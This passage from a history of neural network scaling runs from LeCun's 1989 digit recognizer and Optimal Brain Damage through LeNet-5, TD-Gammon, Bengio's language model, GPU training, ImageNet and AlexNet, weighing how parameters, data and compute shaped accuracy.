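The target was +1 for the correct output unit and −1 for the other nine. The group trained the network with a version of backpropagation that also estimates the curvature of the loss for each parameter, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameter changes. It takes larger steps where the curvature is low. Thirty passes through 9,840 digits took about three days. Karpathy reports in *Deep Neural Nets* that the 9,760-parameter network was trained for 23 passes, or 167,693 presentations of a digit, also in three days.

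After training, the 2,578-parameter network misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the 2,707 test digits. Its roughly 92 test mistakes were all on the 2,007 handwritten digits, an error rate of 4.6% on those. The 9,760-parameter network was tested only on handwritten digits and misread 5.0% of them, or about 100 of 2,007. Most of the apparent improvement from 5.0% to 3.4% therefore comes from adding printed digits to the test set, and a difference of eight mistakes could easily be chance. Two people who later tried the handwritten test digits got about 2.5% wrong.

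A sorting machine can pass doubtful digits to a person, so the group also measured how many digits the network had to reject to get the error rate on the rest down to 1%. The network accepted a digit only if its highest output was high enough, its second highest was low enough and the gap between them was wide enough. It had to reject 9% of handwritten digits, compared with about 12% for the 9,760-parameter network and 14% for Denker's reader. The 9% is somewhat optimistic, because the group chose the three cut-offs using the test set. If rejections were independent, the network would accept all five digits of only about 62% of zip codes, leaving the rest to people, and about 5% of the accepted zip codes would contain a mistake.

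Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of the mistakes to badly cut digits and another quarter to wrong labels. Some of the rest were ambiguous even to people, and the network failed for no visible reason in only a few cases. A larger network would have had little left to correct, although the lower human error rate suggests that some of the badly cut digits were still readable.

After training the network for days on a workstation, the group moved it to an AT&T DSP-32C, a commercial signal-processing chip on a board inside a personal computer with a video camera. The system classified 10 to 12 digits a second from camera to answer, limited mainly by the step that scaled the digits to a standard size. Given digits already scaled, the chip classified more than 30 a second. At one multiply-add operation per connection, that took about 3 million operations a second, a quarter of the chip's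 peak rate.

Guinness World Records lists the 1989 work as the *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, with a success rate of 95%. This is accurate only if Denker's partly hand-designed reader does not count. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* made a narrower claim in its abstract, that "a single network learns the entire recognition operation", starting from the normalized image.

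### The principle of few parameters

Le Cun and colleagues wrote that the "basic design principle is to minimize the number of free parameters" without reducing the network's computing power too much. A network with fewer of these adjustable numbers can represent fewer functions, including fewer wrong ones that happen to fit the training examples. Designers can use knowledge about the task, such as that a stroke means much the same wherever it appears, to decide which parameters to remove.

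They based the principle partly on an earlier experiment by LeCun. He drew 12 examples of each digit with a computer mouse and placed each drawing at four horizontal positions, which made 480 images of 16 by 16 pixels. He trained five networks on 320 of the images and tested them on the other 160. All five learned the training images perfectly.

| Design | Connections | Parameters | Test images correct |
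|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| 12 fully connected hidden units | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers, local patches | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Local patches, weight sharing in one layer | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Local patches, weight sharing in both layers | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

The best network had the most connections and the fewest parameters, and the group carried this combination over to the zip codes. However, the experiment is weak evidence that the accuracy came from having fewer parameters. Adding 12 hidden units to the simplest network increased both its parameters and its accuracy. Among the last three designs, the number of parameters fell by only 14% while the error rate fell from 11.5% to 1.6%. Weight sharing also suited this test unusually well. LeCun split the images at random, so the training set usually contained the test drawings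 in slightly different positions, which favored a network that responds the same way to a shifted stroke. The results support building the right knowledge into a network, and reducing the number of parameters is only one effect of doing so.

### Optimal Brain Damage

The 2,578-parameter network came from cutting down the 9,760-parameter one. Le Cun, Denker and Solla described the method in *Optimal Brain Damage*, presented at the same conference. Citing Baum and Haussler's theory and their own experience, they argued that networks with too many weights for a fixed amount of training data generalize badly. Networks with too few cannot represent the data, so the aim is to find the parameters that a trained network does not need.

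They defined the saliency of a parameter as the amount by which the loss rises if the parameter is set to zero. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each parameter in turn and running through the training set again. Instead they approximated the loss E near the trained network. If each parameter uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, then

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to parameter i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ measures how parameters i and j interact. Once training has settled at a minimum the slopes are zero, which removes the first sum. The last sum would need about 6.5 million numbers for a network of 2,600 parameters, so they left it out and assumed that deletions do not affect one another. Deleting parameter k changes it by −uₖ, and its saliency is therefore

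sₖ = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

Simply deleting the smallest weights can remove the wrong ones, because saliency also depends on curvature. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.02 has a saliency of 0.0025, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 0.01, so the larger weight is safer to delete. Computing all the curvatures takes about as much work as one round of backpropagation, and the group already had a procedure for it because their training method used the same curvatures.

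The full method is to train the network, delete some parameters with low saliency, train it again and repeat. Le Cun and colleagues tried it on the 2,578-parameter network. The formula predicted the rise in the loss well for the first 800 deletions or so, about 30% of the parameters, before the neglected terms became important. Deleting by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in the loss on either the training or the test set.

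They had made the earlier cut, from 9,760 parameters to 2,578, by hand. They charted the saliency of every parameter and were surprised to find that large groups were expendable. The biggest saving came from removing the second-to-last layer, which had 30 units. Each unit had a weight for each of the 192 units below it, so the layer and its connections to the ten outputs held 6,100 parameters. Connecting the 192 units directly to the outputs takes 1,930. The larger network also had a separate bias for each of the 960 units in its convolutional layers, while the smaller one has only one bias for each of its 16 maps.

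Removing the layer multiplied the squared error by ten on the training set and raised it by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. The two measures can disagree because an output can move away from its target of +1 and still be the highest of the ten. The training error rose much more than the test error, which suggests that the layer had mostly learned details of the training examples.

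Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, improved on Optimal Brain Damage by including the interactions between parameters, and reported that the older method often removes the wrong weights. In a follow-up a year later, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues still favored small networks. They wrote that "the fundamental theory of generalization favors simplicity", and that networks with fewer weights typically did better in practice than large ones with the same training error.

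The pruning results only partly support this principle. They show that a trained network can lose most of its parameters without getting worse, but not that the extra parameters were harmful. Le Cun and colleagues reported a large gain in speed but only a slight gain in accuracy. The method also has to start with the larger network, because a parameter's saliency is known only after training.

### Was this the recipe?

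Le Cun and colleagues opened the NIPS paper by saying that its main point was that large backpropagation networks can recognize real images without "a large, complex preprocessing stage". They fed the network pixels and emphasized that their method relied more on learning and less on hand-designed processing than Denker's had. They found that it scaled better than small artificial problems had suggested, and preliminary results with letters as well as digits led them to think that it would extend directly to larger tasks. *Optimal Brain Damage* likewise predicted that networks would become "even larger and more structured" as applications grew more complex. Karpathy found the *Neural Computation* paper remarkably modern, since it presents its dataset, architecture, loss function, optimization method and error rates as a paper would today.

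LeCun's group built networks that were large in units and connections, but they also set out to minimize the number of parameters. The conclusion to the NIPS paper describes a network with "many connections but relatively few free parameters". The number of connections determines how much computation the network does on each image, and the number of parameters determines how much it has to learn from the data. In a dense language model, the two numbers are nearly the same for each token. In the 2,578-parameter network, an average of 38 connections shared each parameter, compared with fewer than seven in the 9,760-parameter network.

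The group also limited the principle to a fixed amount of data, and data was scarce. The 9,760-parameter network had fewer than one training digit per parameter. Its successor had almost four, still short of the ten in Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb. The principle is compatible with using more parameters once there are more examples, and the prediction of larger networks fits that reading. But nothing in the group's two NIPS papers suggests that adding parameters would itself improve accuracy.

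Martin and Pittman, of the research consortium MCC in Austin, Texas, tested the principle directly in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, a paper from the same conference. They trained networks on digits from the amount boxes of real bank cheques. Of their 40,000 digits, they used up to 35,200 for training and 4,000 for testing. Like LeCun's group, they gave the network grey-scale pixels and used backpropagation to learn the features.

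They varied the number of hidden units from 50 to 383, which raised the number of parameters from 18,560 to 142,103. Smaller networks did not generalize better. They also compared a fully connected network of 62,210 parameters with one of 4,857 that used local patches and weight sharing. The second did only slightly better, and mainly when the training set was small. The amount of data made far more difference. With the largest training set, their best network misread 4% of new digits, close to the 3.4% that a person misread in the same images. They got similar results with handwritten capital letters, where the best error rate was 5%.

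Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb would have required about a million examples for the largest of these networks to reach 90% accuracy, but Martin and Pittman found that about 5,000 were enough. They suggested that gradient descent tries only a tiny share of the functions a network could represent, so the total number of those functions is a poor guide to how well it will generalize. They noted that they usually stopped training when the error on the training set reached 2 to 3%, which helps prevent overfitting, though they saw none when they trained for longer on large training sets. They also acknowledged that a network with fewer connections runs faster, and that local patches with shared weights help when a character can appear anywhere in the image.

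They advised spending limited resources on collecting a very large, representative training set before experimenting much with the network's design. Their largest network had 55 times as many parameters as LeCun's smaller one, and their largest training set had more than three times as many digits. Their work therefore matches the recipe more closely than LeCun's does, although they found that a large network did no harm, while more data clearly helped.

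## Cheque reading, backgammon and word statistics, 1990 to 2008

In 1989, LeCun's group at Bell Labs had worked to remove parameters from their digit reader. In the 1990s they began adding parameters again because they had more data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had collected digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, which gave the group 60,000 training examples instead of fewer than 10,000. A larger network might make better use of these examples, but training one to find out could take weeks.

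### Predicting error from small training runs

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, described a cheaper way to find out. A learning curve shows how a method's error changes with the number of training examples, l. As l grows, the test error falls and the training error rises, because a longer list of examples is harder to fit. Both approach the same value, a, which is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The group, also at Bell Labs, modelled the two curves as power laws:

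E_test = a + b/l^α

E_train = a − c/l^β

If the two exponents are equal and b equals c, which they treated as a convenient simplification, then

E_test + E_train = 2a

E_test − E_train = 2b/l^α

The sum of the two errors is a flat line on logarithmic axes, and their difference is a straight line with slope −α. A researcher can therefore measure both errors for a few small training sets, fit the two lines and extend them to larger ones.

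Suppose a network trained on 10,000 examples has a test error of 5% and a training error of 1%, and with 40,000 examples the errors are 4% and 2%. The two errors add up to 6% both times, so a is half of that, or 3%. The difference between them halves when the data quadruple, so α is ½. With 160,000 examples the difference should halve again, to 1%, which puts the test error at 3.5%. More data would never bring the test error below 3%, so reaching 2% would require changing the network.

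Cortes and colleagues tried the method on LeNet, the group's name for the small 1989 network, and on a version with extra feature maps. By 12,000 digits the larger network was clearly going to do better, but they wanted to know by how much before giving it three weeks of computer time. From three small runs, they predicted that its error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old network's. The error measured in the full run agreed well with the prediction.

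Modern scaling laws for language models have much the same form as the 1993 formula, a constant plus a power of the amount of data, but they also include the number of parameters. In 1993 each network had its own curve, and the formula could not predict the curve of an untrained network. Some methods do not follow the formula, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, includes curves on which more data makes performance worse.

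### LeNet-5

The group learned from measurements of this kind that their digit networks needed more capacity, and they eventually built LeNet-5, which LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) presented in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. Like its predecessor, it alternates convolution with subsampling, first with 6 feature maps and then with 16. Above these are layers of 120 and 84 units, then ten outputs. The second of these layers has 84 units because each output compares their values with a fixed picture of its digit, 7 pixels by 12, that the researchers drew by hand.

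LeNet-5 has 60,000 trainable parameters and about 345,000 connections. Four fifths of the parameters belong to the layer of 120 units, which shares no weights because each of its feature maps has only one unit. On average, each parameter is used in fewer than six connections, compared with 38 in the 1989 network, which had 2,578 parameters. Most of the added parameters were therefore in the part of the network with the least built-in knowledge about images.

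Training the network for twenty passes through the 60,000 digits took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. It misread 0.95% of 10,000 test digits. LeCun and colleagues checked for overfitting and found none, although they had only one training digit per parameter. They also trained the network on 15,000 and 30,000 digits, and concluded from the three results that training on more than 60,000 would reduce the error further.

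The group had no more images, so it used a program to make another 540,000 by randomly shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting the originals. The training run stayed the same length, so the network was trained on each image only about twice. Its error fell to 0.8%, about 13 fewer errors in 10,000 digits. That improvement is slightly larger than the uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points the group gave for its error rates.

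The same study compared networks of very different sizes on the same digits. (The parameter counts for the fully connected networks follow from their layer sizes.)

| Network | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (the small 1989 design) | About 2,600 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | About 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.95% |
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | About 239,000 | 4.7% |
| Fully connected, 1,000 hidden units | About 795,000 | 4.5% |

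Among the convolutional networks, those with more parameters made fewer mistakes. But LeNet-1 beat a fully connected network with 300 times as many parameters, so on this amount of data the design mattered far more than the size. The larger of the two fully connected networks did no worse than the smaller, which LeCun and colleagues called "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that training uses a network's full capacity only gradually, an explanation that Caruana's group argued for two years later.

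### Reading cheques

An automatic cheque reader can save a bank money once it reads half of all cheques correctly and gets no more than 1% wrong, leaving the rest to people. LeNet-5 was one stage of a system that met this standard. The first stage searched the cheque for anything that might be the amount, and the second cut each candidate into pieces in many different ways. LeNet-5 then scored every piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish, and a final stage chose the best-scoring string that made a valid amount.

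The group first trained this version of the network on 500,000 images of characters, plus distorted copies, and then on characters cut from real cheques. On 646 machine-printed business cheques the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a network that "was bigger and trained on more data", better use of the rules for valid amounts, and a software design that made adjustments easier.

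NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and banks in the United States began using it in June 1996. The number of cheques it read is uncertain, because the paper gives the figure as millions a day in three places and millions a month in a fourth.

LeCun and colleagues' main message was that better systems come from "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics". This is close to the recipe of large networks and large datasets, and they expected the reliance on learning to grow with faster computers and more data. Their cheque reader followed the message only in part. They had worked out how to pass derivatives back through all the stages, so that the whole system could learn from cheques labelled only with the right amount. But in the business-cheque system, this joint training adjusted few of the parameters and contributed little, and people still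 wrote the rules for finding and cutting up the amount.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM generated training examples instead of collecting them, by having his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, play against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that the network takes in a board position and estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could move to and picks the best. The weights start out random, so at first both sides play at random and a game can last thousands of moves.

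The difficulty is that a game's result says little about which moves were good. Tesauro used a method called temporal difference learning, which trains each estimate to match the one that follows it. If Yₜ is the estimate after move t, the weights w change by

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = η (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

where k runs over the moves up to t, η is the learning rate and ∇Yₖ is the derivative of an estimate with respect to the weights, which backpropagation supplies. If the estimated chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.6 in one move, the rule raises the estimate for the earlier position. With λ set to 0.7, the position before that gets 0.7 times the weight in the correction, the one before that 0.49 times, and so on. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

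An early version received only the positions of the pieces, through 198 input units. It had 40 hidden units and about 8,000 parameters. Yet it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Tesauro then added those features to the new program. The table combines figures from *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, with a result for version 3.1 from the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*.

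| Version | Hidden units | Games of self-play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 40 | 300,000 | Level with the best programs |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | Lost 13 points in 51 games against experts |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Won 6 points in 20 games |
| 3.1 | 160 | Over 6,000,000 | Lost 8 points in 100 games |

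(Tesauro reports 200,000 games for the first version, and the textbook's own text lists 160 hidden units for version 3.0.) At 50 to 60 moves a game, 1.5 million games come to at least 75 million positions, over a thousand times the number of digits LeNet-5 was trained on.

The table is poor evidence about the effect of network size. Version 2.0 had half as many hidden units as version 1.0 and did better, but it had also played more training games and could look ahead at the opponent's replies. Later versions looked further ahead. Luck also has a large effect on the results of a few dozen games with dice. Tesauro's experiments without hand-designed features are better evidence. He reported "good scaling behavior", meaning that larger networks with more training played substantially better. He expected more hidden units and more games to bring further improvement.

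TD-Gammon changed how human experts played certain opening rolls. For thirty years they had moved a single piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated another move higher, a few leading players tried it with success, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished from tournaments.

The approach did not carry over easily to other games. According to *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, a plain network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak public program, while a network with the structure of Go built into it learned much faster. Tesauro thought that backgammon was unusually suitable. The dice force the program into varied positions, a small change in position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, and simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to play better than a human beginner. He also pointed out that a financial market,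 unlike a board game, can't provide unlimited practice.

### A neural network that predicts words

Text is another source of examples that need no labelling, since each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next. In the 1990s the standard way to predict the next word was to count word sequences. A trigram model takes the previous two words, finds every place where that pair occurs in the training text, and calculates how often each word came next. If the pair never occurs there, the model backs off to the last word alone. Such models are called n-gram models, where n is the length of the sequence including the predicted word. IBM researchers who used a trigram model in 1992 wrote, in a passage that Liu reproduces, that linguistically the idea "seems almost moronic", because it captures local patterns purely by counting and misses meaning entirely.

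Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) illustrated the difficulty in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Someone who has read "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should find "A dog was running in a room" more plausible, but a table of counts treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols. Adding more text helps only slowly, because a vocabulary of 18,000 words allows nearly six trillion trigrams and a text of 14 million words contains at most 14 million of them.

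Their network gives each word a list of numbers, its feature vector, and learns these along with everything else. To predict a word it looks up the vectors of the preceding words and joins them into one long vector x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary,

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

and turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Here tanh is an S-shaped curve, b and d are biases, and W, U and H are tables of weights. If "cat" and "dog" end up with similar vectors, a sentence about one changes the predictions for the other. Each training sentence therefore informs the model about a great many similar ones.

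Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on two bodies of text.

| | Brown corpus | Associated Press news |
|---|---|---|
| Training words | 800,000 | 14 million |
| Vocabulary | 16,383 | 17,964 |
| Perplexity of the best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
| Perplexity of the network mixed with a trigram model | 252 | 109 |

Both network results come from averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model. On the Brown corpus the network alone scored 276, so about 40% of the gain came from the averaging. Lengthening the context from two words to four improved the network's predictions but hardly changed those of the n-gram models.

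The gain on the news text was smaller, about 7%, and took much more computation than an n-gram model needs. The network looked at five previous words, with 100 numbers for each word and 60 hidden units. The formula for its size gives 11.9 million parameters, nearly 200 times as many as LeNet-5. Five passes through the text took about three weeks on 40 processors, because every prediction requires a score for each of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary, while an n-gram model only looks up a few counts. The network showed no sign of overfitting when training ended, so longer training might have improved it.

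### Two trillion words without a network

Other researchers kept the simple methods and increased the data. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research trained several standard classifiers to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could use a billion words where earlier work had used a million or fewer. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the choice of classifier mattered less than the amount of text. They suggested that the field reconsider spending its money on algorithms instead of data.

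Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google went much further in 2007 with *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. They counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion tokens of text, and their largest model stored about 300 billion n-grams. The usual methods for handling unseen sequences were too slow at that size, so they used a rule they named Stupid Backoff. If a five-word sequence occurs in the data, its score is its count divided by the count of its first four words. Otherwise the program drops the earliest word, tries again and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores aren't proper probabilities, but with enough text the rule worked nearly as well as the best method, and the translations kept getting better as the data grew.

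In 2009 the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued in an essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that repairs a photograph by finding a matching piece in another photograph. It worked poorly when it had thousands of photographs to search and well when it had millions. This ability seems to have appeared at a certain scale in a system with no large neural network, although two collection sizes are too few to show whether the improvement was sudden.

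More data alone produced more fluent translations and better choices between similar words, but an n-gram model still could not use words outside its window. A model that uses only the four previous words cannot match a pronoun to a name ten words earlier, however much text it is trained on, and lengthening the window makes most sequences too rare for useful counts. The number of parameters in Bengio's network grows only in proportion to the length of the window, and what the network learns about one word also applies to similar words. By 2007, separate groups had a suitable kind of model and the data to train it, but a single pass through two trillion words would have taken more than 1,600 years at the speed of Bengio's cluster.

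### Why the networks stayed small

Few people were trying to build large networks between 1990 and 2010. Liu writes that the neural network community "silently disappeared" in those years, with no public quarrel like the one over *Perceptrons*. "Disappeared" is an overstatement, given the cheque readers and TD-Gammon.

The people who did build large networks mostly said that earlier computers had been too slow. LeCun and colleagues wrote that in 1989 a network like LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed, so they had not considered it. If each connection takes six operations per example, training took about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for the 1989 network, 2.5 × 10¹² for LeNet-5 and 4 × 10¹⁵ for Bengio's news model. A later experiment supports the view that computers were the obstacle. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* reports that Bengio's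 design, scaled up on modern hardware, predicts text much better than expected. With short contexts it beats a basic Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The experiment also used newer training techniques, so not all of the improvement comes from faster machines.

Google had enormous numbers of machines in 2007 and used them to count word sequences. This was sensible at the time, because counting is easy to divide among computers that rarely communicate, whereas the processors training Bengio's neural network had to exchange results at every word. Also, the best evidence for the network was a 7% gain on 14 million words, and nobody knew whether that gain would hold on a corpus a hundred thousand times larger.

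A shortage of labelled data explains the history of computer vision better than the history of language processing. Caltech-101, a standard dataset for object recognition in the mid-2000s, had about 9,000 pictures. A large network had little chance to show an advantage with so few examples. Learning from text or self-play needed no labels and was limited by computing power instead.

Deep networks were also hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the curve at every layer, and the slope of the usual S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers that factor alone can shrink a derivative by a factor of a million, as Sepp Hochreiter showed in 1991. LeCun's group partly solved the problem by using a curve whose overall gain was about 1 and setting the starting weights according to the number of inputs. LeNet-5 trained reliably with seven layers. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton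 and two colleagues trained a deep network without convolution by preparing it one layer at a time. Its error on the digits that LeCun had used was 1.25%, which was worse than LeNet-5's 0.95%, but the result encouraged people to try deep networks again. Training problems can't be the main reason that convolutional networks stayed small.

The support vector machine gave researchers a good reason to work on something other than neural networks. It classifies a new example by comparing it with selected training examples, chosen so that the boundary between two classes is as far as possible from both. Training has a single best solution, which a computer can find reliably, and the user does not have to design any layers. Much of the early work was done at Bell Labs by colleagues of LeCun who wanted to beat LeNet-1, and LeCun and his co-authors acknowledged that they had succeeded. One support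 vector machine had an error rate of 1.1% on the digits without any built-in knowledge of images, and would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. The ordinary version needed about 14 million multiply-add operations to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. LeCun and his co-authors predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow with the size of training sets, but this gave researchers with only a few thousand examples no reason to prefer them.

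Opinion in the field also turned against neural networks. In 2003 Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft recalled that in 2000 the organizers of the NIPS conference had noticed that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, and those with "support vector machines" more likely. This might reflect prejudice or weaker papers. An interviewer whom Liu quotes remembered the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller saying, in about 2003, that neural networks were the best at reading handwriting but too ad hoc to be worth pursuing. In the same conversation, Norvig called LeCun's digit work "over-engineered" and recalled people discussing what to change for the sake of a single image. He now thought its success should have been a sign that the approach was good. Simard's group, meanwhile, reduced the error on the same digits to 0.4% with a convolutional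 network and better distortions.

Companies and funders also influenced the research, though their influence is less well documented. AT&T split itself up in 1996, and by 1998 the people who had built the cheque reader worked for two separate companies. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme led by Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio.

Reviewers' unfriendliness can explain why so few people worked on neural networks, but not why the networks of those who carried on were small. Bengio's group believed in the method and trained its network on a cluster for three weeks, yet stopped after five passes through 14 million words.

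## Graphics chips, ImageNet and translation, 2009 to 2014

The 40 processors that trained Bengio's language model in the early 2000s had to exchange results at every word. By 2009, consumers could buy a graphics card with hundreds of simple processors on one chip, all sharing the same fast memory. Chipmakers had designed these cards for video games, to compute the colours of many pixels at once. The cards also suit neural networks, because the chip can compute each unit's weighted total without waiting for the other units in the layer.

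At first, programmers had to express every calculation on a graphics chip as a drawing operation. The chipmaker Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its graphics cards, but demand was weak. Understanding AI reports that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and fell for the next three years. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

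### Why large networks gain most

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much faster a graphics card could train a network. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, 99.5% of which was spent copying the numbers to and from the card. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent it the examples in large batches. The table gives the time to process a million examples.

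| Weights | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The graphics card's speedup grew with the size of the network, because a larger network gives the card enough independent calculations to do while it waits for data from memory. Going from 4.2 million weights to 45 million made training 42 times slower on the ordinary processor but only nine times slower on the card. Researchers who switched to graphics cards could therefore train much larger networks in a reasonable time.

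Raina and colleagues estimated that a network with 100 million parameters would take about a day to train on a graphics chip instead of several weeks. Similar networks in recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. These were deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data without backpropagation, but backpropagation consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications. The experiments measured only speed, so to argue that larger networks would also be better, they cited the word-counting work at Microsoft and Google, where simple models had beaten complex ones because they could use far more text.

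### Back to handwritten digits

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested the accuracy of large networks on the digits that LeCun had used for LeNet-5. The Swiss group, which included Jürgen Schmidhuber, trained five networks by ordinary backpropagation on the same model of graphics card that Raina's group had used. The networks had fully connected layers, with no convolution or shared weights.

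| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, and its second guess was right for 30 of those. The previous record was 39 errors, so the improvement could be chance. But the earlier record-holders had used convolution and trained their layers one by one in advance, and this network did neither. Many researchers had thought that deep networks could not learn without such help. The graphics card trained the network about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have taken roughly six months.

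Before each pass, a program applied new distortions to all 60,000 training images. It rotated, stretched and slanted the digits and added wobbles like those caused by a writer's hand muscles. It rotated the 1s and 7s less than the other digits because they are easy to confuse with each other. The network was hardly ever trained on the same image twice, and Cireşan and colleagues said this was why it did not overfit despite having 12 million parameters.

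LeCun's group had rejected fully connected networks in 1989 because it thought they had too many parameters to generalize. Cireşan's best network had nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as the 1989 group's small network, or about 200 for every original training image, and it made far fewer mistakes than LeNet-5. This result doesn't contradict the 1989 principle of using few parameters, because LeCun's group applied that principle only to a fixed amount of data. Both groups also used the knowledge that a slightly shifted or slanted 7 is still a 7. LeCun's group built some of that knowledge into the network through weight sharing. In 2010 Cireşan's group put it into the training images, which took extra computing time.

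The distortions probably mattered more than the size. In 2003 Simard's group had used similar distortions to get an error rate of 0.70% from a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. The 1998 networks with one hidden layer of 300 or 1,000 units had misread more than 4% of digits when trained without distortions. Convolution also remained useful. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reached 0.31% by combining several plain networks, and a year later convolutional networks got below 0.3%. Still, the 2010 paper concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

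### How Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet

Distorted copies of training images can teach a network that a digit may slant, but it needs pictures of leopards to learn what a leopard looks like. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor at Princeton, set out to collect pictures of every kind of object that people commonly meet. She had read an estimate that a person recognizes about 30,000 kinds. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed the verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories.

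Her group found candidate pictures with Google's image search and needed people to check them. Understanding AI recounts that she first planned to hire undergraduates but calculated that they would take more than 18 years. She then learned of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people anywhere do small tasks for pay. Using it cut the time to two years, even with three people checking each of the 14 million images.

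Colleagues doubted that existing recognition methods would benefit from so many pictures. One mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". The conference that accepted her paper in 2009 gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then started an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images. The results of the first two years seemed to prove the doubters right. A support vector machine won in 2010 with a result only slightly better than existing work. Another won in 2011 and barely improved on the first, and Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

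### AlexNet

In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Alex Krizhevsky built it at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, and Hinton, their supervisor, using a very fast program he had written for convolution on graphics cards. Others later named the network AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes eight layers of trained weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. The fully connected layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, with one unit in the last layer for each category. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

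The table compares it with LeCun's networks. (The number of connections and the compute for AlexNet follow from its layer sizes, at six operations per connection for each training image.)

| | Small 1989 network | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,578 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Connections | 98,442 | 345,000 | About 725 million |
| Training images | 9,840 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
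| Passes through them | 30 | 20 | About 90 |
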